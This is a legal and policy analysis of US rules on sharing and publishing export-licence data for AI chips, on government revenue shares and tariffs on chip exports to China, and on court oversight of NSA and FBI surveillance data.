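The opinion left companies some protection. Employees of the receiving agency face the same secrecy rules and penalties as Commerce employees, and the Privacy Act can restrict records about individuals. An intelligence agency that receives a licence file under the Paperwork Reduction Act must therefore keep it secret, but it may use the file to choose a target.

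ECRA, which replaced the 1979 Act in 2018, kept the phrase "public disclosure" and widened the protected category from licensing information to nearly everything BIS collects under the Act. It also expressly authorises sharing between agencies, so Commerce no longer needs to infer that permission from old debates. An exporter could argue that "case-by-case" now forbids the class-wide transfers that Simms allowed. The government would probably answer that a general finding of national interest still permits them. It would be hard to get a court to settle this, because section 1762 removes much of the ordinary judicial review.

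Courts have dealt mainly with outsiders who wanted the files. In *Lessner v. Department of Commerce* (1987), a federal appeals court accepted section 12(c) as a valid secrecy statute, although it contained the same "national interest" phrase as its predecessor. In *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. Department of Commerce* (2003), the appeals court in Washington let Commerce withhold licence data from a group that tracks the spread of weapons, even though the 1979 Act had lapsed and the President was running export controls under emergency powers. These cases concerned public access, so they are of little help to an exporter who wants to stop one agency from passing its file to another.

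### October 2021

On 9 November 2020 Michael McCaul, then the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked the Commerce Department for quarterly licensing data on Chinese companies. In his letter, reproduced in the committee's *BIS Oversight Request Renewal* (2023), he requested each applicant's name, the buyer's name in English and Chinese, the buyer's location, the value and the decision. He also requested the date, place and result of site inspections. A committee could make the same request about audits of AI chips.

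BIS took six months to answer, and in May 2021 it sent data on only two companies, the telecoms manufacturer Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. Both were on the Entity List, a US blacklist of foreign companies that suppliers need a licence to sell to.

The committee published the data that October. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS had approved 113 licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers and 188 worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's. McCaul later described the release as bipartisan. The law required a finding by the full committee, and Democrats held the majority, so the release effectively needed Democratic support.

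BIS objected in a statement that accompanied the documents. According to Bloomberg News' *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say*, BIS warned that an "arbitrary snapshot in time" could politicise licensing and misrepresent decisions that four departments had made on national-security grounds. BIS added that the licences did not show whether its policy worked or what the two companies had actually received.

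McCaul argued that the public should know more about export controls. He cited reports that week of a Chinese hypersonic weapon test and said American technology had "likely" supported the weapons programme. The licence data couldn't establish that, because it listed sales to a phone company and a chip factory without tracing any part to a missile. It was much better evidence on whether the Entity List stopped trade, and it showed that the list worked more like a permit system than a ban. In a letter of March 2022, McCaul wrote that, according to the published data, BIS had denied less than one percent of applications to sell to SMIC.

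BIS had a fair point about snapshots, but that supports publishing more context, and the committee released BIS's explanation along with the figures. The worry about politics is harder to answer. This release embarrassed both parties because the licences spanned the end of the Trump administration, which had written the policy they fell under, and the start of the Biden administration, which had kept it. A later release might embarrass only one party.

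Commerce remained slow to share licensing records with Congress. When McCaul became chairman in January 2023, he complained that BIS had produced nothing more in response to his 2020 request and had never answered a March 2021 request for all SMIC licence decisions. The reply to a request for monthly SMIC data had taken nearly nine months and was a two-page letter with no data. He threatened "compulsory process", which usually means a subpoena. Publication may have made officials more reluctant to hand over files, but the delays had started earlier, so it can't be the whole explanation. The statute gives committees a right to the data but sets no deadline for Commerce to provide it.

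### November 2026

The second release concerned AI chips. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, on terms that included a payment to the US government. The following month the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing applications to export the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X to China case by case (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). Until then, it had presumed that it would deny them.

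Lawmakers asked for the H200 licence files almost immediately. In December 2025 the Office of Rep. Meeks announced that Gregory Meeks, by then the senior Democrat on the House committee, and Senator Elizabeth Warren had requested them using the minority's right under ECRA. Some of the contents had reached the press by May 2026, when Reuters reported that about ten Chinese firms had clearance to buy the chip. Unnamed sources identified Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance among them. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told the committee in July that Commerce had provided a confidential list.

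On 19 November the committee published applications to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, of which Commerce had approved more than 879,000. The data cover December 2025 to May 2026. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* lists approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon has named all four as having links to China's military. Together they account for about 31% of the approved chips.

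The documents also named companies that were to install the machines. Reporters had already visited the Chinese offices of two of them, Maginfra and Beijing New Matrix, and found the offices empty, according to Dhar in *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military*. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, called them "fake companies". Another application, from April, was to sell more than 40,000 H200s to a company tied to Megaspeed, the Singapore firm under investigation for smuggling. Nvidia said it never shipped any H200s to that company and never would. Every application had described the risk of diversion as low, a claim outsiders could check against what they knew about the buyers once the documents were published.

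The committee stated that withholding the information was "contrary to the national interest", the finding that ECRA requires. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's announcement, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), leaves unclear who made that finding. It credits the chairman with exercising "his authorities" and mentions no vote. Under ECRA, a chairman can obtain the files on his own, but only the full committee can decide to publish them. A chairman who released confidential files without the committee's determination would break the rule, even if he had good reasons.

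Commerce did not repeat its objection of 2021. Its spokesperson said that the release showed the department's transparency with Congress and that several agencies had deliberated over the licences. The department also defended its decisions by citing the security requirements in the January rule, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Meeks supported publication, saying the public deserved to know how officials decide on technology sales to China.

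The earlier warning about snapshots still proved right. An approval only permits a sale, and in July Kessler had described the number of H200s shipped as "very few". Beijing approved few purchases, and Nvidia later stopped shipping the chip to China. The Business Times, which carried Dhar's report, wrote in a subheading that Commerce had approved the sale of more than 3.4 million chips, but that was the number companies had requested.

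### Whether the rule failed

Congress wrote the power to publish into the rule, so the releases appear to be an intended use of that power, provided that the full committee made the finding each time. They were still a secondary use of the information, because companies had supplied it to get licences and the committee used it to criticise the agency that granted them.

I think the committee's power is defensible because Commerce would otherwise decide alone whether the public could examine Commerce's own decisions.

 

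Both times, the President's own party held the committee's majority, which makes it harder to dismiss the releases as partisan attacks. Reporters and rival officials could assess the decisions only because the names and quantities were public.

The exporters and their customers have a reasonable complaint, though. In 1979, Fascell specifically wanted to keep customers' names from competitors, and the 2026 release revealed to Nvidia and AMD a good deal about each other's customers. The committee that wanted publicity also decided whether it was justified. It did not have to hear from the companies or remove details the public did not need. ECRA sets no penalty for a committee that publishes without good reason, and the Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative acts.

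The details would matter more for a chip record, because the same power would let a committee publish a data centre's address, its rack layout and the names of the staff who met the inspectors. Congress could let committees publish decisions, buyers and quantities but require them to withhold anything that would help someone plan a theft or a missile strike.

Public releases like these two are also the easiest disclosures to study, because anyone can see them. A transfer to an intelligence agency normally leaves nothing for an outsider to find, so the lack of a scandal about such transfers is weak evidence that they are rare or harmless.

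### A newer law with different wording

In December 2025 Congress passed a law under which the Treasury collects information about American investments in certain foreign technology companies. The law's confidentiality rule (50 U.S.C. 4588, *Exemption from disclosure*) differs from ECRA's in ways that matter for chips.

| Point | ECRA section 1761(h) | Outbound-investment law, section 4588 |
|---|---|---|
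| Permitted purpose | None stated for agencies outside export enforcement | "National security purposes" for sharing with agencies and allies |
| Access | Enforcement agencies, other federal agencies case by case, committees on request | Any US government body, allies and partners, if the Secretary authorises it; Congress |
| Retention | No limit | No limit |
| Oversight | Committee leaders and congressional auditors can obtain files | Congress may receive information, but the section gives it no right to demand any |
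| Exceptions | A national-interest finding by the Secretary or a full committee | Includes legal proceedings, the parties' consent and a national-security finding |
| Consequences of breach | None in the subsection; the Trade Secrets Act may apply | None in the section; the Trade Secrets Act may apply |

The newer law lets the Secretary share information that is important to their national-security work, but "only to the extent necessary for national security purposes". This seems to limit the purposes for which the information can be shared. It would be hard to justify giving investment files to trade negotiators who wanted leverage over car tariffs, although a determined official could describe many things as national security.

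The limit may also be weaker than it looks, because the words about national security appear in an exception to the general rule. That rule, as the U.S. Code prints it, exempts the files from the Freedom of Information Act and forbids anyone to make them public. By Simms's reasoning, a rule against publication never stopped the Secretary from sharing the files with another agency, so the Secretary would not need the exception or have to meet its conditions. The counterargument is that Congress must have meant the conditions to have some effect, and courts try not to read a clause as useless. A drafter could avoid the dispute by putting the limit in a separate sentence.

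### One record of 10,000 chips

Suppose an American exporter gets a licence to send 10,000 AI chips to a data-centre company in Indonesia. BIS holds a file with the buyer's name, address, rack layout and customer list, all obtained under ECRA.

The FBI asks for the file because it suspects one of those customers of a fraud that has nothing to do with chips. ECRA requires agencies to exchange information only for export enforcement, so Commerce has no duty to share the file, but it may. The Paperwork Reduction Act permits the transfer, and according to Simms, a ban on public disclosure does not prevent it. The confidentiality rule would apply only if prosecutors later wanted to show the file in open court. Commerce might then have to find that disclosure is in the national interest, or a judge might have to seal the evidence.

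An intelligence agency may not have to ask Commerce. A 1995 executive order, printed in the notes to the U.S. Code, lets the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review any export licence application, and the Defense Department includes the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. A separate enforcement centre has a liaison officer from the intelligence community and exchanges information with it about possible export violations. The CIA, which doesn't enforce export controls, could ask under ECRA's case-by-case sentence. Section 1761(h) would not forbid it from then using the rack layout to plan a wiretap.

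Next, the Japanese government wants to know whether one of the customers is evading Japan's own controls. Section 1761(h) does not mention sharing licence files with foreign governments. A confidential handover is arguably not a "public disclosure", but the Trade Secrets Act still requires legal authority for it, so a cautious official would ask the Secretary for a national-interest finding. Under the outbound-investment law, the official could rely on the language about allies and partners. In either case, American secrecy law would do little to control what Japanese officials did with the file, and the exporter would depend on whatever promises Japan had made.

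The senior minority member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee can demand the file without giving a reason. Commerce must provide it, although McCaul's experience suggests that this could take months. The member may not publish the confidential parts.

A journalist who requests the file under the Freedom of Information Act will be refused. The Secretary could release it in the national interest, and the full committee could release it by making its own finding. A Commerce employee who leaked it would risk dismissal and up to a year in prison under the Trade Secrets Act. The exporter and the Indonesian buyer, however, are free to tell reporters about their own deal, because the rule binds the government. The leaks about H200 buyers in May 2026 may therefore have been legal.

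ECRA does not require anyone to tell the Indonesian company about these transfers, and it does not require Commerce to delete the file when the chips wear out.

### A record created by another statute

Section 1761(h) protects information obtained "under this subchapter". In the law that Congress passed, the phrase was "this part", meaning sections 1751 to 1768 of ECRA. If Congress created a chip record in a free-standing statute, as Cotton's 2025 bill would have done, Commerce would collect the data under that statute, and the protection would probably not apply.

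Commerce could argue that it was using the record to enforce export licences, and that the record was therefore information obtained in connection with "an enforcement activity" under ECRA. That argument might work for an entry that investigators had used in a smuggling case, but it is weak for the thousands of entries about chips that never left their racks.

Congress seems to think that a separate statute must refer to section 1761(h) for the rule to apply. In 2022 it amended the Arms Export Control Act, which covers weapons, to adopt section 1761(h) by name, according to a note in the U.S. Code. The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act would do the same. Mast's own proposal on chip licences, printed by the U.S. House of Representatives, would instead insert a new section 1758A into the relevant part of ECRA, so the rule would automatically cover information collected under that section.

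Without either link, a chip owner would have to rely on the Freedom of Information Act's general exemption for confidential business information and on the Trade Secrets Act. Committee leaders would lose their right under ECRA to obtain the record and might need a subpoena. But a committee that obtained the record would no longer need a national-interest finding before publishing it.

Section 1761(h)'s provision on committee access also covers information obtained under the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules that BIS issues, but its provision protecting information from the public does not mention those regulations. If Commerce carried out a free-standing chip law by amending them, committees could claim a right to the records, but it would be unclear whether the records were protected from public disclosure.

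The June amendment adopts all of section 1761(h), which brings in the permission to share along with the secrecy. Congress doesn't have to adopt both. When it amended the Arms Export Control Act, it adopted some paragraphs from ECRA's list of enforcement powers and left out others, including the power to carry firearms. For a chip record, it could likewise adopt the protection from public disclosure, leave out the case-by-case sentence, and name the agencies that may use the record and what they may use it for.

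## Payments to the US government for chip exports to China

In August 2025 the Trump administration began asking chip companies for a share of their revenue in return for export licences. This was a secondary use of the licensing power. Congress let BIS refuse exports to protect national security and advance foreign policy. Under ECRA's statement of policy, the government should use export controls "only to the extent necessary" for such ends, which do not include raising revenue. ECRA also forbids licence fees, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nobody appears to have asked a court to apply either rule to the chip payments.

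### From 15% to 25%

The first payment concerned Nvidia's H20 and AMD's similar MI308. The administration stopped sales of both chips to China in April 2025 on security grounds, and TrendForce (2025) put Nvidia's expected loss at $8 billion in one quarter. In July the companies announced that Washington would let them resume sales. The licences came two days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, according to a Financial Times report cited by TrendForce. On 11 August Trump confirmed that both companies would pay the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales and said he had originally wanted 20%, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2025).

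The government published no rule setting out the terms. Nvidia told investors later that month that officials expected 15% or more but had not required it by regulation. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in December that her company was prepared to pay, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). Nvidia earned about $60 million under its H20 licences, according to International Business Times UK's *NVIDIA CEO Says White House Asked for $25M Ballroom Gift* (2026), so a 15% share would be about $9 million.

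The government wanted a larger share for the H200, a much more powerful chip. When Trump agreed to its sale on 8 December 2025, he wrote that "$25% will be paid to the United States of America", in a post quoted in Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. Within days there were reports that the chips, which mostly come from factories in Taiwan, would pass through the United States for security screening so the government could treat its share as an import tariff, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elizabeth Warren Demands Nvidia CEO Testify*. On 14 January 2026 Trump signed Proclamation 11002, which imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow group of chips from the next day.

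### The rules against fees and export taxes

Section 1756(c) of ECRA (reproduced by GovInfo) provides that "No fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. The words "in connection with" are broad, and by Trump's account the companies agreed to pay in exchange for approval. Deciding whether to approve an application is surely part of its "consideration". The government could argue that Congress only wanted to stop Commerce from billing exporters for paperwork, and that a share of sales is not a charge for handling an application, because a company that gets a licence and sells nothing owes nothing. Thea Kendler, a former senior Commerce official, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the legal authority was "murky", even if the payments were side deals outside the licensing process.

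Under the Constitution's export-tax clause, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." According to Fortune, some delegates to the Constitutional Convention of 1787, including Alexander Hamilton, wanted the new government to be able to tax exports. They lost, largely because southern states depended on selling crops abroad.

Calling the payment a fee probably wouldn't help the government. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), an exporter challenged a harbour charge of 0.125% of its cargo's value, which the government called a fee for using the ports. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the charge was an unconstitutional tax when applied to exports, because the amount depended on the cargo's value, not on how much the exporter used the port. A 15% share of revenue looks even more like a tax. Derek Scissors, a China specialist at the American Enterprise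 Institute, made a similar point to the Associated Press, and the Tax Policy Center also concluded that the levy appeared to be unconstitutional.

The government has two better arguments. The first is that a chip shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Shenzhen never leaves a US state, so it may not be an article "exported from any State", even though US law controls the sale. The second is that nobody forced the companies to pay, since they could have stayed out of China. Courts are wary of this second argument in other fields. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a Florida agency's demand for money in return for a land-use permit had to meet constitutional limits, even though the owner could refuse. That case concerned the protection of property, so it is only an analogy here.

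Officials made neither argument in court and offered little legal defence of the 15% in public. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said in August 2025 that the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and mechanics.

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, answered questions under oath from four lawmakers behind closed doors on 2 December 2026. One of them, Gregory Meeks, said afterwards that Teter had considered the government's share of H20 sales illegal, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees* gives a fuller version of Meeks's account, in which Trump first demanded 50% of the profits on the H200, and the administration designed the tariff to get around the Constitution after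 Teter objected. Meeks opposes the sales and was summarising private testimony, so the sequence of events may have been less tidy than he made it sound, but the change from a revenue share to a tariff fits his account.

### How the tariff works

A chip bound for China first goes from Taiwan to the United States for testing, and the importer owes a duty of 25% of its value on arrival. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, repairs and several other uses, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains, but not chips that will go on to China. An importer that re-exports goods can normally reclaim most of the duty, a refund called drawback, but the proclamation rules that out, according to Livingston International's *U.S. imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors*. The government therefore keeps the money when the chip leaves for China under an ordinary export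 licence.

The duty largely avoids the fee bar because it is due on arrival, not charged for considering an application. It also has a firmer legal basis. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the President adjust imports that threaten national security, once the Commerce Secretary has investigated and found a threat. The Secretary made that finding on 22 December 2025, according to EY (2026), two weeks after Trump announced the percentage. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed the President to charge fees on imported oil under the same section.

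The tariff could still be challenged in court. Section 232 is for imports that endanger the country, and these chips would enter the country only because the government wanted to inspect them before they went elsewhere. Taxing them does little to reduce American dependence on foreign factories. Routing them through the United States also weakens the argument that they are not exported from a State, since a chip that leaves California for China plainly is. In *Turpin v. Burgess* (1886), the Supreme Court explained that the export-tax clause covers duties on goods because of their "intended exportation". White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* summarizes the new tariff as applying to chips "not intended for use in the United States", which is a similar criterion. A judge could decide that the tariff is really an export tax, or could accept it as a duty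 on imports, which the clause doesn't cover. The second outcome is probably more likely, because courts have usually deferred to presidents on Section 232.

### Who could have sued

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Nvidia and AMD would easily have had standing once they paid, because lost money is the simplest injury to prove. A company that paid the 15% could have sought a refund in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government. An importer that paid the 25% could go to the Court of International Trade, which handles tariff disputes. Section 1762 of ECRA would hinder an ordinary challenge to a licensing decision, but a refund claim based on the Constitution probably wouldn't depend on such a challenge. The government's best defence to a claim over the 15%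 might have been that the company had agreed to pay.

Almost everyone else would have struggled to challenge the payments in court. A Chinese buyer may have paid a higher price, but courts generally reserve tax refunds for whoever paid the tax. A shareholder could try to sue on Nvidia's behalf, but would have to explain why the board was wrong to accept a profitable licence. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), members of Congress usually can't sue the executive for ignoring a statute. Courts treat the complaint that the sales endanger the country as a matter for elections, because millions of people share it.

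Neither Nvidia nor AMD appears to have sued over either payment by early December 2026, and no suit by anyone else is publicly known. The companies probably prefer lower margins to losing the sales, which they can't make without a licence. Bernstein analysts estimated that the 15% could cut gross margins on the chips by five to 15 percentage points, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia, AMD To Hand Over 15% Of China AI Chip Revenue*. A company that won in court would also still need the same officials to approve its next shipment, and they could refuse on security grounds with little risk of review.

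Nvidia was also helping to write the terms. Teter testified that Commerce had shared its proposed conditions for the H200 with the company, which then collected edits from Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others, according to a committee summary described in Daily Sabah's *Nvidia lawyer says alleged Chinese spy sought job at chipmaker*. When the tariff came out, Nvidia said it struck "a thoughtful balance that is great for America", as quoted in Jacobs's *The US formalizes 25% tariff on Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips*. Nvidia is therefore unlikely to sue, whatever its general counsel thinks of the law.

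That left Congress, where two senior Democrats, Meeks and Raja Krishnamoorthi, had written to the Commerce Secretary on 28 July 2025, two weeks before Trump confirmed the 15%. They objected that officials were using chip controls as leverage in trade talks with China, according to the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Committee Ranking Member Meeks and Krishnamoorthi to Trump Administration* (2025). The letter had no visible effect. In November 2026 the top Democrats on the two tax-writing committees opened an investigation of the administration's dealings with Nvidia, and Meeks plans public hearings once his party takes control of Congress in January, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Members can use hearings to establish who proposed what, but not to order a refund.

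### The importers who did sue

A much larger set of payments did reach the courts, the tariffs that President Trump imposed in 2025 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). The Act lets the President respond to a declared emergency by controlling foreign-owned property and transactions. Among other things, the President may "regulate … importation or exportation". Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and put tariffs on goods from most of the world.

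Two groups of businesses challenged the tariffs that April. Learning Resources, which makes educational toys, sued with an affiliated company in the federal district court in Washington. V.O.S. Selections, a New York wine importer, and four other small businesses went to the Court of International Trade, where a dozen states brought a similar case. The Supreme Court decided the appeals together in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* on 20 February 2026. It held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise the President to impose tariffs.

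Chief Justice Roberts started from the rule that the power to tax belongs to Congress. IEEPA's long list of things the President may do to foreign trade and property includes neither tariffs nor duties. The government relied on the word "regulate", but it could not point to another statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. Roberts added that the same phrase in IEEPA covers exports, so if "regulate" included taxing, Congress would have authorised taxes on exports, which the Constitution forbids. This argument bears directly on payments for chip exports.

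The majority split over the major questions doctrine, under which a President who claims a power of great economic importance must show that Congress clearly granted it. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined Roberts in relying on the doctrine as well as the text. The three justices appointed by Democratic presidents thought the ordinary meaning of the text was enough, as SCOTUSblog (2026) explains. In dissent, Justice Kavanaugh found it odd that a President could ban a product but not charge a dollar to let it in. Roberts replied that a tariff differs in kind from the other powers on the list because it raises revenue.

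Kavanaugh's point is also the strongest argument for the chip payments. If BIS may refuse a sale, allowing it in exchange for a payment leaves the exporter better off. The ruling weakens that argument but does not settle it, because the Court was interpreting a different statute. The ruling also did not affect tariffs under Section 232, including the one on the H200.

The table uses the points of comparison from earlier sections, except retention, which concerns data.

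| Point | H20 revenue share | H200 tariff | IEEPA tariffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | National security and foreign policy | Countering a security threat from imports | Dealing with a foreign threat in an emergency |
| Access to the power | President and Commerce, by private arrangement | President, after a Commerce finding | President, after declaring an emergency |
| Oversight | No published rule to review | Court of International Trade | Court of International Trade, then appeals |
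| Exceptions | None in the fee bar or the export-tax clause | Chips for several domestic uses | Some goods and countries |
| Consequences | No known lawsuit | No known lawsuit | Supreme Court held the tariffs unlawful |

The importers were better placed to sue than the chip companies, regardless of the strength of their case. A wine merchant doesn't need a tariff official's permission for the next shipment, so suing carried little risk beyond legal fees. There were also many thousands of importers, and only a few had to be willing to sue. The chip payments fell on two companies, and both needed the government's approval to make the sales.

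The Supreme Court threw out the toy companies' case because they had sued in a court without jurisdiction, but it affirmed the judgment for the wine importer's group, according to *The IEEPA Tariffs Decision in the US Supreme Court (20 February 2026)*. If the toy companies had been the only challengers, the tariffs would have survived that day despite being unlawful. The government had collected the tariffs for about a year, and Kavanaugh pointed out that the majority had not explained whether or how the government should return the money. Trump announced a replacement tariff under a different statute within hours of the ruling.

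None of this proves that the chip payments were illegal, and the government might have won on the geographical argument or on Section 232. Even without a lawsuit, the fee bar and the export-tax clause apparently led the administration to replace an unwritten arrangement with a published tariff, though at a higher rate.

A limit on the licensing power would be stronger if someone who doesn't need a licence could enforce it. In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill that would let Congress block a chip licence by joint resolution. But the President can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of both houses to stop a licence that he had agreed to sell. Setting up an inspector general who must publish any payment tied to a licence would be easier, though publication alone would not get the money back.

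## Court and congressional oversight of US surveillance data

ECRA keeps judges out of most export-control decisions, but US surveillance law gives one court ongoing oversight of how spy agencies use some of the data they collect. The government has declassified many of that court's opinions, so outsiders can see which rules the agencies broke, for how long, and how the judges responded. Most of the evidence comes from two programmes, one that copied Americans' telephone records in bulk until 2015 and one that still collects foreigners' emails and calls.

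### The court and its rules

Congress set up the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978. The Chief Justice chooses its eleven members from among federal district judges. They usually hear only from the government, but they can appoint an outsider to argue for privacy. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), the court can limit or end an agency's authority to collect, and it receives a report of every breach that officials identify.

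The judges rely mainly on minimisation rules, which limit how an agency may keep, search and share data after collecting it. The Attorney General adopts the rules, and the court decides whether they satisfy the statute. One rule is that analysts normally hide Americans' names in the reports they circulate, so a report might say that a suspect phoned "a U.S. person". Another agency that wants the name has to show that it needs it. In 2025 the National Security Agency (NSA) revealed 24,487 identities on request, nearly twice the previous year's number. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) attributes the increase to one report on foreign hackers.

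Other rules limit how long agencies can keep data. For example, the NSA had to destroy telephone records after five years. In 2014 Congress set a similar limit for communications that agencies intercept without a court order, but it doesn't apply if everyone in the conversation is foreign. There is also a national-interest exception, which lets the head of the agency that wants the data keep messages longer by finding that national security requires it and notifying the intelligence committees.

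### Telephone records and the alert list

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, let the FBI ask the court for business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. In May 2006 the court accepted that Section 215 could cover all of a phone company's call records. The NSA began receiving these records every day. They showed who had called whom and when, but not what anyone had said.

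Judge Reggie Walton explained this decision in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2 March 2009). Nearly all the records concerned people the FBI was not investigating, which would ordinarily have been reason enough to refuse. The court agreed because the government swore that the archive was vital and promised strict rules on searching it. An analyst could start a search only from a phone number that met a standard of "reasonable, articulable suspicion", meaning that specific facts tied the number to particular terrorist groups.

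The NSA broke this rule almost from the start. Every day it compared the incoming records with an "alert list" of numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts, and software flagged any match. On 15 January 2009 the list held 17,835 numbers, but only 1,935 of them (about 11%) met the standard. Yet the government had told the court that every number on the list met it. The government first made this claim in an August 2006 report, which put the list at 3,980 numbers, and repeated the description in later reports.

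NSA staff said they had thought the rule covered only "archived" data, not records on their way into the archive. Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity", since it would let the NSA avoid the rule by choosing where to store the records. The government pointed out, more convincingly, that after a match only qualifying numbers could trigger the next step, in which software traced a number's contacts through the archive. This limited what the NSA did with the other 15,900 numbers, but the daily comparison was still a kind of access that the court had forbidden.

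The Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009) recounts how the breach came to light. Department lawyers heard how the list worked at a briefing at the NSA on 9 January 2009 and emailed the same day to ask if they had understood correctly. The NSA largely confirmed their understanding on 14 January, and the department notified the court the next day. The NSA then tried to repair the software, loaded the wrong list, and shut the process down on 24 January. NSA lawyers had approved procedures in May 2006 that, on a close reading, revealed the problem. The lawyer who drafted the first report to the court had asked colleagues to check that it was true, and none of them corrected it.

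Manual searches also broke the rules. In April 2008, 31 analysts searched the records using 2,373 foreign numbers without first checking that the numbers met the standard. The analysts did not realise they were searching that database. The NSA retrained them and changed the software so that analysts had to switch on access deliberately. Over the following winter, two analysts still searched using another 280 unchecked numbers. Walton concluded that the search rules had "never functioned effectively".

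The judge let the NSA go on collecting records but barred it from using them until it had regained the court's confidence. Technical staff could still access the database to fix it. Analysts needed the court's permission for each search unless they were countering an imminent threat to someone's life, in which case the government had to report the search by 5 p.m. on the next working day. The court returned routine decisions to the NSA that September.

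Congress extended section 215 in 2010 and 2011, but most Americans learned of the bulk collection programme only in 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about it. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 ended the bulk collection and required more public reporting. OpenODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Reports 2013–2024*, an unofficial archive, notes both changes.

Congress removed the government's archive of phone records instead of tightening the rules for searching it. Phone companies kept the records, and agencies needed a court order to get those linked to a specific number or other search term. A chip law could likewise leave location logs with Nvidia or a data-centre operator and let the Commerce Department ask about particular chips it had reason to suspect. That would make it much harder to pass the whole record to another agency, but it would also make smuggling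 patterns across many buyers harder to spot.

### Section 702 and the FBI's searches

Congress added section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008. It lets intelligence agencies obtain communications from American providers without a warrant if the target is a foreigner believed to be abroad. The government estimates that it had 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 268,590 two years earlier. Once a year, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the categories of intelligence that the agencies want and their rules for choosing targets and handling the data, but it doesn't approve individual targets.

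When a target emails an American, the agencies collect the American's messages as well. FBI agents can then search the collection for that American's name or phone number, again without a warrant. The table gives the number of search terms linked to Americans, using figures from ODNI and an official fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*.

| Year to November | FBI search terms linked to Americans | Change |
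|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | |
| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% |
| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% |
| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% |

These figures are only a rough guide to how often agents search. The FBI counts each term once, however many times agents use it, which lowers the totals. But if one term in a batch of 50 concerns an American, it counts all 50, which raises them. The first figure the government published, up to 3.4 million for 2021, included repeats, so it isn't comparable with these.

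The court's April 2022 opinion, which the government released in May 2023, recorded more than 278,000 improper searches, according to Lawfare's *FISA Court’s Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained*. Anchorage Daily News (2023) dates the searches to 2020 and early 2021. A search had to be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime, but EPIC (2023), a privacy group, reported that agents had looked up racial-justice protesters and donors to a political campaign. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites some 467 searches about defence contractors, made without specific information that foreign adversaries were targeting those companies.

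Judge Rudolph Contreras called the problems "persistent and widespread" and warned that he might cut the number of FBI staff with access. He still approved the programme, citing changes the FBI had already made to its procedures.

Congress wrote several of those changes into law in April 2024, in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. The FBI's software must now leave section 702 data out of a search unless the agent opts in. Before searching the data for an American, the agent must write down a reason and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer, and the Justice Department must audit the search within 180 days. The Act also banned most searches made solely to find evidence of a crime. A proposal to require a warrant failed in the House, 212–212.

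The same Act widened what the agencies may collect by adding the international trade in drugs that drive overdose deaths to the definition of foreign intelligence. In February 2025 the court rejected the first application to use this power because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not spell out the stricter test for information about Americans. It approved a revised version in April. Under the Act, the duty to hand over data also now covers almost any service provider with access to equipment that may store or transmit communications. Hotels and restaurants are exempt, but a data centre that rents out AI chips could well be covered.

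### The lapse of June 2026

Section 702 has always had an expiry date. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* notes that Congress has generally changed the law when renewing it. ECRA has no expiry date, so lawmakers who dislike its sharing rules have no scheduled renewal at which to change them.

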